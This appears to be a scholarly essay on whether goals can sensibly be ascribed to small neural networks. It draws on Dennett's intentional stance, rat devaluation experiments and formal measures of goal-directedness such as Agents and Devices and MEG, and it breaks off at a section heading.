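Ascribing a goal to a network adds little if the network is small enough to read. The Pong rule with three adjustable numbers compares the height of the paddle with the height of the ball. "It wants to be level with the ball" is about as long as the rule and predicts nothing more. Nobody can tell what a network with millions of weights will do by reading them, so ascribing a simple goal to it may make its behavior much easier to predict, even if the network does no search and has no representation of winning.

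A goal description should be compared with the shortest device description that anyone can find, not with the full list of weights, which is usually the longest. The Pong network has nearly 1.7 million weights, but much of its play seems to follow from "keep level with the other paddle", which is no longer than "win points" and predicts the collapse better. For the Go network, nobody has found a short device description that predicts its moves well. Someone might still find one, which would weaken the case for ascribing a goal to the network.

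That seems to make the network's goal depend on our ignorance. Dennett considers an extreme form of this worry, which he credits to the philosopher Robert Nozick. Martians who could calculate the path of every particle would never need to ascribe beliefs to people. Dennett replies that they could predict each movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he orders 500 shares by phone, but they would miss the fact that countless other movements, by him or by someone else, would have had the same effect on the market.

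Researchers are in the Martians' position with any network whose weights they have, because they can run it to see what it does. McCarthy gives several reasons for ascribing beliefs and goals to a program even when its complete listing is available. The program's surroundings may be unknown or too slow to simulate. No finite number of runs can establish a general claim about what it will do. The difference between two programs may also be easiest to state as a difference in what they believe. The last two reasons matter most for Go networks. Two networks that started from different random weights may have no recognisable internal similarities, yet both will rescue a threatened group of stones. The description "it is trying to win" applies to both, even though studying the weights of one would not help explain the other.

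Dennett uses the Game of Life as an example of a system whose mechanism is completely known. It is a grid of cells that are either on or off, and one simple rule determines each cell's next state from how many of its eight neighbours are on. In principle, a pattern of about ten trillion cells could work as a general-purpose computer and so play chess. Anyone could calculate the pattern's future without error by applying the rule trillions of times. Someone who realised that it was playing chess could guess its next move in their head, at some risk of being wrong.

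### Block's lookup table

If having a goal depends only on predictable behaviour, how the system produces that behaviour is irrelevant. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) defends *psychologism*, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent does depend on the processing behind it. On this view, two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation and still differ in intelligence. Block's example is a machine that stores every sensible conversation of up to an hour. At each turn, it finds one that begins the way the present conversation has gone and prints the next line. It would talk as well as a person does, but Block thinks it would have no intelligence at all.

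The same argument applies to goals. Under the intentional stance, we would ascribe the same goal to a table that listed a good move for every Go position as to a player who thought about winning.

No such table could exist, however. Each of the 361 points on a Go board is black, white or empty, which allows $3^{361}$ arrangements, or about $10^{172}$. Even though some are illegal, four million weights can't hold a separate answer for each of the rest. Dennett argues in *True Believers*, though not in reply to Block, that adding ten percent more inputs or more freedom of action tends to multiply the complexity a designer has to build in, so a brain that copes with the world must use some compact and extendable scheme. A Go network that plays well must also exploit regularities, but these could be about which shapes on the board are good, so this doesn't show that the network represents winning.

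A lookup table is easy to build for a narrow enough task. Tic-tac-toe has only a few thousand positions, and a table of good replies never loses. Dennett has to accept that this table has a goal in the same thin sense as the thermostat, but this is a small concession if the objective is only a behavioural one.

In *True Believers*, Dennett distinguishes the pattern in a system's behaviour from any matching pattern inside the system, and says that one can doubt the internal pattern without doubting the behavioural one. Block's argument is a strong objection to inferring an internal objective from behaviour, but it doesn't count against ascribing behavioural objectives.

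A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, disputes Block's own case. It argues that the talking machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than the process that produces it, reveals the machine's lack of intelligence.

### Goals for everything

Another complaint is that the stance makes it too easy to ascribe goals, since even a bottle cap would count as wanting to keep the water in. Dennett applies the stance to clams, to apple trees that are "cautious" about concluding that spring has come, and even to lightning, which an electrician once told him always wants to find the best way to the ground.

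Dennett accepts that these cases are varied, but he doesn't divide them into systems that really have beliefs and systems that only seem to. In his view, if engineers kept adding to a simple thermostat until it had a genuine representation of its surroundings, no single step would mark the change. The differences are a matter of degree, though they can be enormous. He excludes the lectern because ascribing beliefs and desires to it gives us no predictive power that we lacked before.

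Dennett's account still includes the thermostat, which some of his allies would exclude. Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a *unity condition*, which requires a goal to unify cases that no single mechanism covers. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells. No single chemical explanation covers just those cases, but "it wants food" does. A thermostat fails the condition because one mechanism covers all its cases. This amendment is useful for small networks. If the Pong network only follows the other paddle, it fails too. A Go network that attacks, defends and gives up stones in order to win elsewhere has a much stronger case for passing.

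### Patterns or projections

*Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) takes seriously the possibility that the processes we call goal-directed share only the reaction they provoke in us, which is known as the *projectivist* view. Biologists and philosophers have applied the term "goal-directed" to processes as varied as a tadpole's growth into a frog, a salmon's return to its stream and the control of body temperature. Understanding how one of these works tells us nothing about how the others do. Psychologists have also found that people tend from an early age to see purposes where there are none.

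Okasha thinks we can defend the idea that goal-directedness is a single objective feature of the world only if goal-directed processes share some internal feature, most plausibly a representation of the goal that helps to bring it about. He argues that behaviour alone is compatible with too many different goals. He also gives an example in which attributing a goal misled people. *Portia* spiders make long detours to reach their prey, even losing sight of it on the way, and appear to survey the route before setting off. Experiments showed that the spiders follow a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in their field of view.

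Dennett answers the charge of projection by comparing the intentional stance with astrology. Astrologers also see patterns everywhere, but nobody has got rich by betting on those patterns, though some have by selling them. People who bet on what others will do, based on what those others believe and want, win far more often than they would by chance. The spider doesn't count against his view, because the rule about lines predicts its behavior better than beliefs and desires do.

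The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Okasha asks whether everything people call goal-directed belongs to one natural kind, and his doubts are convincing. Whether we can predict a particular network's behavior from a goal is a narrower question, and it can have a clear answer even if thermostats, tadpoles and Go networks have nothing deep in common. Okasha himself allows that Dennett may be right to deny a sharp line between real and "as if" intentionality, since there can be clear cases of each without one.

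### What becomes of the category error

McCarthy separates two questions that critics of small networks tend to conflate: whether ascribing a belief or goal to a machine is legitimate, and whether it is useful. The ascription is *legitimate*, he says, when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is *useful* when it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. On this view, one can meaningfully ascribe a goal to anything, including the lectern, but the ascription is useful for only some things. Saying that the lectern wants to stay put is meaningful but not useful, because it doesn't help us understand, predict or repair the lectern.

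Rejecting Dennett's standard doesn't make it a category error to ascribe objectives to low-capability networks. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, whom Dennett treats as his main opponent, held that beliefs are real only if structures in the brain correspond to them. By that standard, one would have to look inside each network for a structure corresponding to the objective, and might or might not find one.

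The pragmatic version of the objection still stands, as a comparison between two descriptions to be made for each network. Some researchers have turned this comparison into a calculation of probabilities. For the platform-game agent, "it is trying to reach the right-hand end" and "it just moves right and jumps" fit equally well so far. A level where the only route to the right-hand end starts with a long walk left would separate them, because an agent trying to reach the end would turn round, while one that just moves right and jumps would stay pressed against the wall.

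## Behavioural criteria from the study of animals and people

A level that starts with a long walk to the left shows whether an agent can reach a familiar goal by an unfamiliar route. Psychologists have run similar tests on animals for decades, starting from a view of animals much like the critics' view of small networks. Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, quotes William James's 1890 remark that living creatures, seen from outside, are "bundles of habits". Psychologists then ran experiments to find out which behaviour is only habit.

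### The same end by different routes

The philosopher Ernest Nagel, drawing on earlier work by Gerd Sommerhoff, gave two marks of a goal-directed process. *Plasticity* means that the system can reach its goal along different paths and from different starting points. *Persistence* means that internal adjustments keep the system moving toward its goal when something disturbs it. Okasha reports that Nagel's example was the water content of human blood, which the body keeps at about 90% whether someone has just drunk a litre of water or run for an hour.

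A marble in a bowl also ends up at the bottom from any starting point, and returns there after a push. Nagel wanted to exclude the marble, so he added a condition called orthogonality. Roughly, whatever makes the correction must be able to vary independently of what it corrects. The marble fails because its distance from the bottom fixes the force that pulls it back. Okasha finds this condition somewhat obscure. He also doubts that any purely behavioural definition can exclude the marble and still handle harder cases, such as a salmon swimming towards a home stream that has dried up.

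The Pong rule with three adjustable numbers meets all of these criteria, since it returns the paddle to the ball's height even after the paddle is knocked away, and the paddle and ball heights can occur in any combination. Persistence and plasticity are therefore reasonable evidence of a behavioural objective but very weak evidence of an internal one.

The biologist Daniel McShea, who has revived the two criteria, attributes persistence to a larger structure outside the moving thing that guides it, as a chemical gradient guides a bacterium towards food. This fits the Pong network rather well, since the opponent's paddle seems to have guided the network, which stopped persisting without it.

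Persistence towards an end can also mislead an observer about which end it is. Okasha discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton that move up and down each day. According to Wright, experiments with artificial light show that the plankton are keeping the light around them constant. Evolution probably favoured this because of a benefit that usually goes with the light level, such as avoiding predators. A lamp separates the light level from that benefit, much as moving the coin separated two possible goals for the platform-game agent.

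### The rat that no longer wants the food

A harder test is to make the outcome worthless and see whether the animal still works for it. Adams and Dickinson reported the first success with this method in 1981, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. The best-known version is an experiment Adams published the next year, which Nelson describes in detail.

1. Rats learned to press a lever, and every press brought a food reward. Some rats earned 100 rewards and others 500.
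2. Half the rats in each group then got the food without pressing for it, followed by an injection of lithium chloride, which made them sick. The other half got a harmless injection and no food beforehand.
3. All the rats went back to the lever, which now delivered nothing.
4. In a final session, the lever delivered food again.

The third step is the important one because pressing no longer brought food. If it had, a rat could have learned from the now disgusting taste to stop pressing. Without the food, a rat that had been sick had reason to press less than the others only if it combined two things it had learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is bad.

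Among the rats that had been made ill, those that had earned 100 rewards pressed the lever significantly less than healthy rats with the same training. Those that had earned 500 pressed about as much as their healthy counterparts. They too had stopped liking the food, since they cut back once the lever delivered it again. Psychologists call the first group's pressing *goal-directed* and the second group's a *habit*, an action that a situation triggers regardless of what the action will bring. People have habits in this sense too. One person in a diary study set out to get the car but stopped on the way through the back porch to put on boots and a gardening jacket.

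Habit formation depends on more than the amount of training. In other experiments, rats that had learned two actions for two different rewards stayed goal-directed even after long training. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes rats that could earn food only while a 30-second tone was playing. They were still goal-directed after about 1,054 rewarded presses, though about 360 can be enough to produce a habit in the usual procedure. A habit did form when every tone brought a reward. Bouton thinks animals stop paying attention to their actions once the results are predictable.

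A related test checks whether the animal keeps track of the link between its action and the outcome. Dickinson and colleagues (1998) had rats press two levers for pellets until they had earned either 120 or 360 rewards on each. Both levers then continued to deliver pellets, but a sugar solution also arrived at random times about 30 seconds apart, and pressing one of the levers delayed it. The rats with less training pressed that lever less, while the rats with more training kept pressing both.

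Dickinson calls an action goal-directed only if it passes both kinds of test. *GOALIATH*, a later theory of goal-directed behaviour, describes the two requirements as a *desire criterion* (wanting the outcome) and a *belief criterion* (knowing what leads to it). Okasha considers the second requirement too strict. He argues that an animal could act on something like a belief and a desire without being able to learn a new causal link whenever an experimenter creates one.

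### Stored values and predicted outcomes

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains agents with rewards, has a simple explanation for the two kinds of pressing. Suppose a rat has learned that pressing a lever for pellets is worth 10 and pulling a chain for sugar is worth 6, and the pellets then become worthless.

| Action | Outcome | Stored value | Predicted value before the change | Predicted value after it |
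|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press the lever | Pellets | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Pull the chain | Sugar | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A *model-free* learner keeps one number for each action, and adjusts it only after taking that action and receiving some reward $r$:

$$Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \alpha\,[\,r - Q(a)\,]$$

The stored number, 10, doesn't show that it came from pellets. So if the pellets lose their value while the rat is away from the lever, the number stays at 10 and the rat goes back to pressing.

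A *model-based* learner works out the value when it needs it, from what each action leads to and what each outcome $o$ is now worth:

$$Q(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,V(o)$$

Once $V(\text{pellets})$ is 0, pressing is worth 0 and pulling the chain is worth 6, so this learner switches to the chain without having to press the lever again.

The model-free learner would eventually switch to the chain. If $\alpha$ is 0.1 and each press brings a worthless pellet, the lever's stored value falls from 10 to 9, 8.1, 7.3, 6.6 and then 5.9, and the learner switches after the fifth press. The rats with 500 rewards did roughly this when food came back. While the lever delivers nothing, a stored value falls at the same rate in sick and healthy rats, so the evidence is the difference in pressing between the groups, not the decline itself.

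In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, Daw, Niv and Dayan propose that the brain uses both methods. Looking up a stored value takes little computation, while predicting outcomes takes more but makes better use of limited experience. They suggest that the brain relies on whichever method is less uncertain at the time. Stored values are unreliable after a few rewards and much more reliable after hundreds, which would explain why long practice tends to produce habits.

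Brain damage can separate goal-directed behaviour from habit. Drummond and Niv (2024) describe rats with damage to either the dorsolateral striatum or the prelimbic cortex. Both groups press a lever for food much as healthy rats do before the food loses its value. But rats with striatal damage remain goal-directed despite long training, while those with prelimbic damage press from habit even after short training. This is good evidence that different mechanisms can produce the same trained behaviour.

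Deep Q-learning and policy gradients, the methods used to train networks on Pong, are both model-free. This term describes how training adjusts the parameters, not what the finished network computes, so a network trained this way is not necessarily limited to habits. Researchers have found planning inside an agent trained with a model-free method.

### Goals that combine with other things

Abel and Ho treat devaluation as a test of whether a goal combines with new knowledge. If an experimenter moves the water in a maze and a rat soon stops going to the old place, the rat has combined its goal with what it now knows about the water's location.

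Their paper is theoretical and reports no experiments. It mainly proposes borrowing a distinction from linguistics between the form of an expression (its syntax) and its meaning (its semantics). The form of a goal is whatever the agent uses to represent it, such as a reward function or a logical formula. In the account they develop most fully, the meaning of a goal is a ranking of policies from better to worse. "Eat out less" and "cook at home more" have nearly the same meaning, but the second is easier to plan with because it is simpler to think of one dish to cook than of all the restaurants to avoid.

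In these terms, a behavioural objective has a meaning but need not have any form inside the agent, while an internal objective has both.

Some rankings are also beyond the usual way of writing goals down. Abel and Ho report an earlier proof that no reward function that looks only at the current state can express every division of policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A small example shows why. Suppose a robot passes two junctions and should turn the same way at both, though it doesn't matter which way. Let $l_1$ and $r_1$ be the rewards for turning left and right at the first junction, and $l_2$ and $r_2$ those at the second. Then left-left has to beat left-right, and right-right has to beat right-left:

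$$l_1 + l_2 > l_1 + r_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad r_1 + r_2 > r_1 + l_2$$

The first inequality requires $l_2 > r_2$ and the second requires $r_2 > l_2$, so no choice of rewards satisfies both. A reward that depended on both turns together could fit the behaviour. Failing to find a simple reward function that fits an agent's behaviour therefore doesn't show that the agent lacks a goal.

An agent that behaves oddly when given two goals at once may still be combining them correctly. Abel and Ho imagine a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and, for motivation, also aims to beat the previous day's time. Unless the runner also minds getting slower, the best way to meet the added goal is to slow down and then speed up, over and over.

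One could test a network for composition by training it to reach a red object on some levels and avoid a blue one on others, with an input that specifies the task, and then specifying both tasks at once. A small feedforward network (one that passes its inputs straight through its layers and keeps no memory) might succeed if it had been trained on enough related combinations. But the Pong network has no input that specifies a goal, so it can't be given two at once.

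### What a network with fixed parameters could pass

Devaluation is awkward to apply to such a network. If it were given an input for hunger and trained to press only when hungry, it would stop pressing when full, but it could do that with a rule that doesn't involve predicting food.

A better test would make one outcome less attractive without changing general hunger. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* did this by letting mice drink freely for 45 minutes before each test. On one day they drank the flavour they had earned by pressing, and on the other a different flavour. The mice drank similar amounts on both days, but those with little training pressed less after drinking the flavour they had earned. A network could still pass this test by using a separate rule for each flavour if its training had covered both cases, so the test must use a change in value that was not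 in the training.

A network with fixed parameters and no memory can detect such a change only if its inputs show it. Rats also need evidence of the change. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes earlier experiments in which a single bout of illness reduced lever pressing only in rats that tasted the sugar again before the test. The network's stored 10 would never change, so the network would keep pressing even as worthless pellets dropped in front of it, which the rats with 500 rewards did not do.

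However, a chess program that searches ahead for checkmate would fail the devaluation test in the same way. Its goal is built in, so it would keep looking for checkmate even after checkmate had been made worthless. Yet it compares outcomes before every move, which is more than most definitions of an internal objective require. A system can therefore fail the test and still have a goal, if that goal cannot change.

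Animal studies also give reason not to read too much into a failed test. Bouton reports that a rat's habit can become goal-directed again after a change of surroundings or an unexpected reward, and concludes that habit learning suppresses the link to the goal without erasing it. Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence, pressing a lever and pulling a chain, for a sugar solution. Half the rats had the lithium injection immediately after the sugar session and the other half six hours later, too late for them to connect the illness with the sugar. In the next day's test, the first half performed the second action less than the others did, but not the first action, so by the usual standard the same rats passed the test for one action and failed it for the other.

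Passing the test was not conclusive in that experiment either. Balleine and colleagues think the action nearest the reward resulted from a simpler process, in which cues associated with the food directly affect behaviour. They think the earlier action depended on what the rat had learned about the food's value. When they let rats taste the sugar again before the test, the earlier action declined too. *Fractionating the all-or-nothing definition of goal-directed and habitual decision-making* recommends limiting conclusions to the specific change an experimenter made, which seems right for networks too.

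For a small network, changes that appear in its input are more informative. If a wall blocks the usual route, a planner with an unchangeable goal can still find another way, while a network with only a few local rules will get through only if those rules happen to suit the new layout. A network that kept finding new routes to the same end, but still sought that end after it had become worthless, would be best described as having an inflexible goal. The Pong network shows little sign of even an inflexible goal, since it could not play when its opponent's paddle was out of view.

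## Formal measures of goal-directedness

Dennett left it to the observer to judge whether a goal or a mechanism describes a system better. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned that judgement into a calculation in *Agents and Devices*. They calculate the probability that a system is an *agent* from a record of what it observed and did. They call a system an agent if a goal explains its behaviour better than a direct rule from inputs to outputs, and a *device* if the rule explains it better.

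### Agents against devices

The calculation goes as follows.

1. Take a large set of possible devices and give each a weight. Average the probabilities that they give to the recorded actions, and call the result $M_d$.
2. Take a set of possible goals and weight them too. For each goal, find the best actions in every situation, and suppose that the system usually takes one of them but errs at some unknown rate. Average over goals and error rates to get $M_g$.
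3. Treat agents and devices as equally likely at the start, and apply Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{record}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

Orseau and colleagues tried this in a small grid world with walls and four coloured balloons, where a triangle can move up, down, left or right. A device chooses its move based on what is in the cell ahead (six possibilities) and which way it last moved (four). It can assign any of the four moves to each of the 24 combinations, so there are about 280 trillion possible devices. An agent has one of only four goals, each to reach a particular balloon.

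For example, suppose the triangle takes ten steps to the right along a straight corridor, always with empty floor ahead. The red balloon is to the right and the others are to the left. The device average gives the first step a probability of 1/4, and after $n$ identical steps it gives the next one $(n+1)/(n+4)$. The product over ten steps is 1/286. If the goal is the red balloon, the probability of another best move after $n$ of them is $(n+1)/(n+2)$, and the product over ten steps is 1/11. Red is one of four possible goals, so dividing by four gives 1/44. The ten steps are therefore 6.5 times as probable if the triangle is an agent as they are if it is a device.

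Orseau and colleagues report the negative natural logarithm of each probability, so a lower value means a higher probability. A difference of $c$ between two values means odds of $e^c$ to 1.

| What the triangle did | Device cost | Agent cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Followed the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
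| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, which was 36 steps away | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

If a system runs in circles, the odds are more than 250 million to 1 that it is a device rather than an agent. The four goals don't help predict its moves, since guessing at random among four moves would give a log loss of only 34.7 nats over 25 steps. If it goes straight to a balloon, the odds are about 940 to 1 that it is an agent. The slow trip to the blue balloon is also classified as an agent's behaviour, despite thirty wasted steps, because the balloon was hard to reach and no simple rule leads there. Neither description predicts the random walk better than guessing, which would give a log loss of 138.6 nats.

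In another run, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon, turned away before reaching it and went to the green one. Modelling the triangle as a device gave a score of 64.49, and modelling it as an agent with one fixed goal gave 92.14. Lower is better, so it was classified as a device. Orseau and colleagues then let agents change their goals, with a probability of $1/(t+1)$ at step $t$. The agent score for the same movements fell to 30.30, and the triangle was classified as an agent.

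The wall-following result has a similar weakness. Orseau and colleagues mention that one might say the triangle "wants to avoid walls", but the calculation never tried that goal, because it included only balloons. A rule such as "turn right at a wall" might well have won anyway, but a cost of 45.55 shows only that the triangle wasn't going to a balloon. The experimenters also chose the triangle's moves themselves, so these are tests of the method on clear cases, and no trained network took part. (Langosco and colleagues later used the comparison between agents and devices in their definition of goal misgeneralisation.)

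### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) proposed maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a measure of the degree to which a system is goal-directed. MEG is how much better one can predict the system's choices by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

They write the goal as a *utility function* $U$, which assigns a number to each outcome. They also need to say how someone who pursues the goal imperfectly would behave. For every average utility that some policy could achieve, they take the policy that achieves it while being as random as possible, so that it builds in no assumptions beyond the level of success. The score of a policy $\pi$ comes from whichever of these model policies $\pi^*$ predicts it best:

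$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi^*}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_D \left(\log \pi^*(D \mid s_D) - \log \frac{1}{n_D}\right)\right]$$

The sum runs over the system's decisions $D$. At each one, $s_D$ is what the system observes and $n_D$ is the number of options.

Their example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it with probability 0.8. Let the utility be 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The model policies then go towards the cheese with probability

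$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+e^{-\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ measures how strongly utility affects the choice. At $\beta = 0$ the mouse might as well toss a coin. The best prediction comes at $\beta = \ln 2$, which gives exactly 0.8. The average log probability of the mouse's choices is then $0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2$, or −0.50, against −0.69 for a coin toss. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the most possible for one choice between two options.

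A mouse that avoids the cheese with probability 0.8 also scores 0.19, because $\beta$ can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, and the score is always zero for a goal that the system's actions can't affect. The maximum score rises with the number of decisions and options, so raw scores from different tasks aren't directly comparable.

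When the goal is unknown, researchers can search through many utility functions and take the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure with both known and unknown goals in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and must reach the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row between them. On 30% of moves, wind pushes the agent one square up. It gains 10 points at the goal, loses 10 on the cliff and loses 1 elsewhere. In one experiment they enlarged the goal from one square to four and scored the best policy for each size.

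| Squares in the goal | Score for the actual reward | Highest score found for any goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the actual reward falls as the task gets easier, apart from a slight rise at the end. In an easier task, more policies do well by accident, so success is weaker evidence of a goal. The right-hand column stays high because the best policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, so it seems to pursue a narrower goal than the one that produced it. With a one-square goal, the search found a utility function that scored lower than the actual reward, although the actual reward should be among the candidates. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their search can miss the best utility function, so its result is only a lower bound.

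They also scored policies that made random errors. With an error rate of 10%, the score was 2.4 for the actual reward and 26.1 for the best goal found. At 50% the scores were 0.20 and 2.9, and at 90% both were close to zero. The score of 2.4 is surprisingly low for a policy with so few errors, probably because MEG's model policies make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas these policies erred just as often beside the cliff as away from it. *Agents and Devices*, which assumes one error rate everywhere, would probably have rated these policies as more goal-directed.

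### Small size and missing search

Both calculations use only situations and actions, not the number of parameters or what happens inside the system. A planner and a lookup table that always acted alike would therefore get the same result. Orseau and colleagues say that an entirely reactive system can strongly invite the intentional stance, citing AlphaGo's policy network as an example. Critics who think an objective requires internal search can reply that both methods measure the wrong thing, but neither method supports denying that a network has goals just because it is small.

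The measures differ on the Pong rule with three adjustable numbers. If the utility is how closely the paddle matches the ball's height, the rule should get a high MEG score, because knowing that goal predicts its moves far better than guessing does. In a comparison with devices, the rule would probably not count as goal-directed, because it is itself a very short device description. The comparison with devices is the better test of the pragmatic objection that a direct rule predicts just as well as a goal, because a high MEG score does not answer that objection.

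Poor performance lowers the scores, although small size does not, so the scores can underrate agents that pursue a goal badly. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate goal-directedness from ability by first estimating what a model can do and then comparing its behaviour with the best it could achieve using those abilities. Another of its tests measures whether a model starts again after the 15-block tower it is building falls down partway through. How long a model keeps going is a less reliable measure, because language models can get stuck repeating themselves, and duration doesn't distinguish habit from deliberate effort. The same would apply to a small network with fixed parameters, which may persist only because it has no way to stop.

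### Priors, variables and situations

The result in the corridor example depends heavily on the choice of hypotheses. With a hundred equally likely goals instead of four, and still only one that fitted, the agent's figure would drop from 1/44 to 1/1,100, and the same ten steps would favour a device by nearly 4 to 1.

Orseau and colleagues also consider a more general set of hypotheses, which contains every device that a computer could simulate, with more weight on shorter programs. But some of these programs consist of a planner with a goal written into it. Any agent can therefore also be described as a device, and the description grows by no more than the length of the planner, so no amount of evidence could favour the agent description by more than that. They suggest penalising devices for the computing time they need. Agents are still not penalised for the time they spend planning, however,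 so nearly everything may then look like an agent. To restore the balance, they propose counting the length of each goal twice. This may be a sensible correction, but it is the researchers' choice and does not follow from the system's behaviour.

MEG depends on which variables the utility function covers. If the platform-game agent is heading for the right-hand end and researchers measure only whether it gets the coin, the score may be misleadingly low. The score may also change if they record the agent's exact position instead of whether it reached the end. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that a low score is a lack of evidence for goal-directedness, not evidence against it.

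Both measures also depend on which situations the system encounters. MEG averages over the situations a policy encounters, so two policies that differ only in their first move can go on to encounter different situations and get very different scores. On levels where the coin is always at the far right, "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" make the same predictions, so no calculation based only on those levels can distinguish them.

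Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, make changed situations part of the definition. For them, an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. They imagine a mouse on ice between two squares. It goes the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

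$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

and if it chooses left, 0.30. Now move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and let the mouse find out. If it switches to the left, the cheese was a reason for its choice.

A stone that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent by Kenton and colleagues' test, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. They think the method of Orseau and colleagues could mistake the stone for an agent, since its behaviour is perfect for stopping the water. They also object that the behaviour of a system with a single yes-or-no choice already has such a short description that ascribing a goal can't shorten it.

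Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent is more favourable to critics who doubt that small networks have objectives. It requires that a system would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A thermostat alone is not an agent, because it would behave the same way if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with its design process is an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. By the same reasoning, Kenton and colleagues say that a trained policy with frozen parameters generally isn't an agent, while the training process is. The Pong network is not an agent under this definition, but size isn't the reason, since a much larger frozen network that couldn't adapt through its inputs or memory wouldn't be one either.

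The test is also partly arbitrary, because someone must label some variables as *mechanisms*, the settings that govern how other variables behave. MacDermott and colleagues show that one can diagram essentially the same mouse with or without those labels, and that the test finds an agent only when they are present. The test also gives a yes-or-no answer, whereas MEG measures the degree of goal-directedness.

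### A goal for every policy

A more basic difficulty is that any behaviour perfectly fits some utility function. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same situation, so it is optimal under a utility function that gives one point for that action and zero for any other. Every such policy therefore gets the highest possible MEG score if the utility function may refer to the system's own actions.

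Preferring simple explanations does not obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide behaviour into a reward function and a *planner*, the procedure that turns the reward into actions. They were interested in learning what people want by watching them, and suppose that the observer already knows everything a person would do. These three accounts still fit perfectly:

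- The person doesn't care about anything, and the planner produces these actions whatever the reward is.
- The person wants to perform exactly these actions, and the planner picks whatever is rewarded most at once.
- The person wants to avoid exactly these actions, and the planner picks whatever is rewarded least.

Any correct account of a person's behaviour in terms of their objectives and rationality must contain about as much information as the behaviour itself. Trivial accounts, such as one in which the person is fully rational and wants only to do exactly what they do, contain hardly any more, so they are among the simplest available. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the account we would find reasonable is more complex. They conclude that observers need assumptions about how rational a person is, and that they can't get these assumptions from observation.

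*Agents and Devices* and MEG both make such an assumption by fixing the planner in advance. They suppose that a system with a goal takes good actions, apart from certain kinds of error, and search only for the goal. The trivial goal then has little advantage over the device description, because it has to list what the system does in every situation and is therefore about as long. "It is trying to win at Go" is much shorter than a list of the network's moves. MacDermott and colleagues also address the trivial goal in a different way, by letting the utility function refer only to results, such as the agent's position, and not to the system's actions.

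Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, favour sparse goals, which reward only a few things. In the version of their measure that uses sparse goals, a policy is goal-directed if it appears more often among the best policies for randomly chosen sparse rewards than among randomly chosen policies. They estimate the ratio of these two frequencies by training a classifier to predict which group a policy came from. If the classifier gives a probability of $p$ that the policy came from the first group, the score is $p/(1-p)$, so a probability of 0.8 gives a score of 4.

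In tests on 10,000 small artificial worlds, the more goal-directed policies tended to avoid actions that left them where they were, and this was the most useful clue for identifying them. Xu and Rivera also applied the idea to a language model with seven billion parameters. Their classifier could detect from the model's internal activity whether its last round of training had scored every word or only a few. This is a weaker test of goal-directedness because it detects how dense the training signal was and relies on the assumption that a sparser signal makes a model more goal-directed.

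McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove a general form of the triviality result in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They describe a system by a world it supposedly believes it is in and an event that counts as success. A description is acceptable if the system's policy gives the best chance of success in that world. Every system has at least one acceptable description. A deterministic system has one in which its policy is the only best one, because any departure from that policy makes success impossible.

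A Pong network that always picks its highest-rated move is deterministic, so it fits this description too. We could say it believes that it must play exactly as it does or lose everything, but we couldn't use that belief to predict its next move without already knowing the move. McGregor and colleagues accept that such descriptions are rarely useful and that their framework doesn't yet show which descriptions are better than others. They present their result as a challenge to anyone hoping to recognise agents by some special feature of their behaviour.

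If every system has an acceptable goal description, then no system is of the wrong kind to have one, which counts against the categorial version of the objection. But it also means that merely saying a network has a goal is uninformative. An informative claim has to specify the goal, what attributing it to the network predicts, and how accurate those predictions are.

### The case against an objective measure

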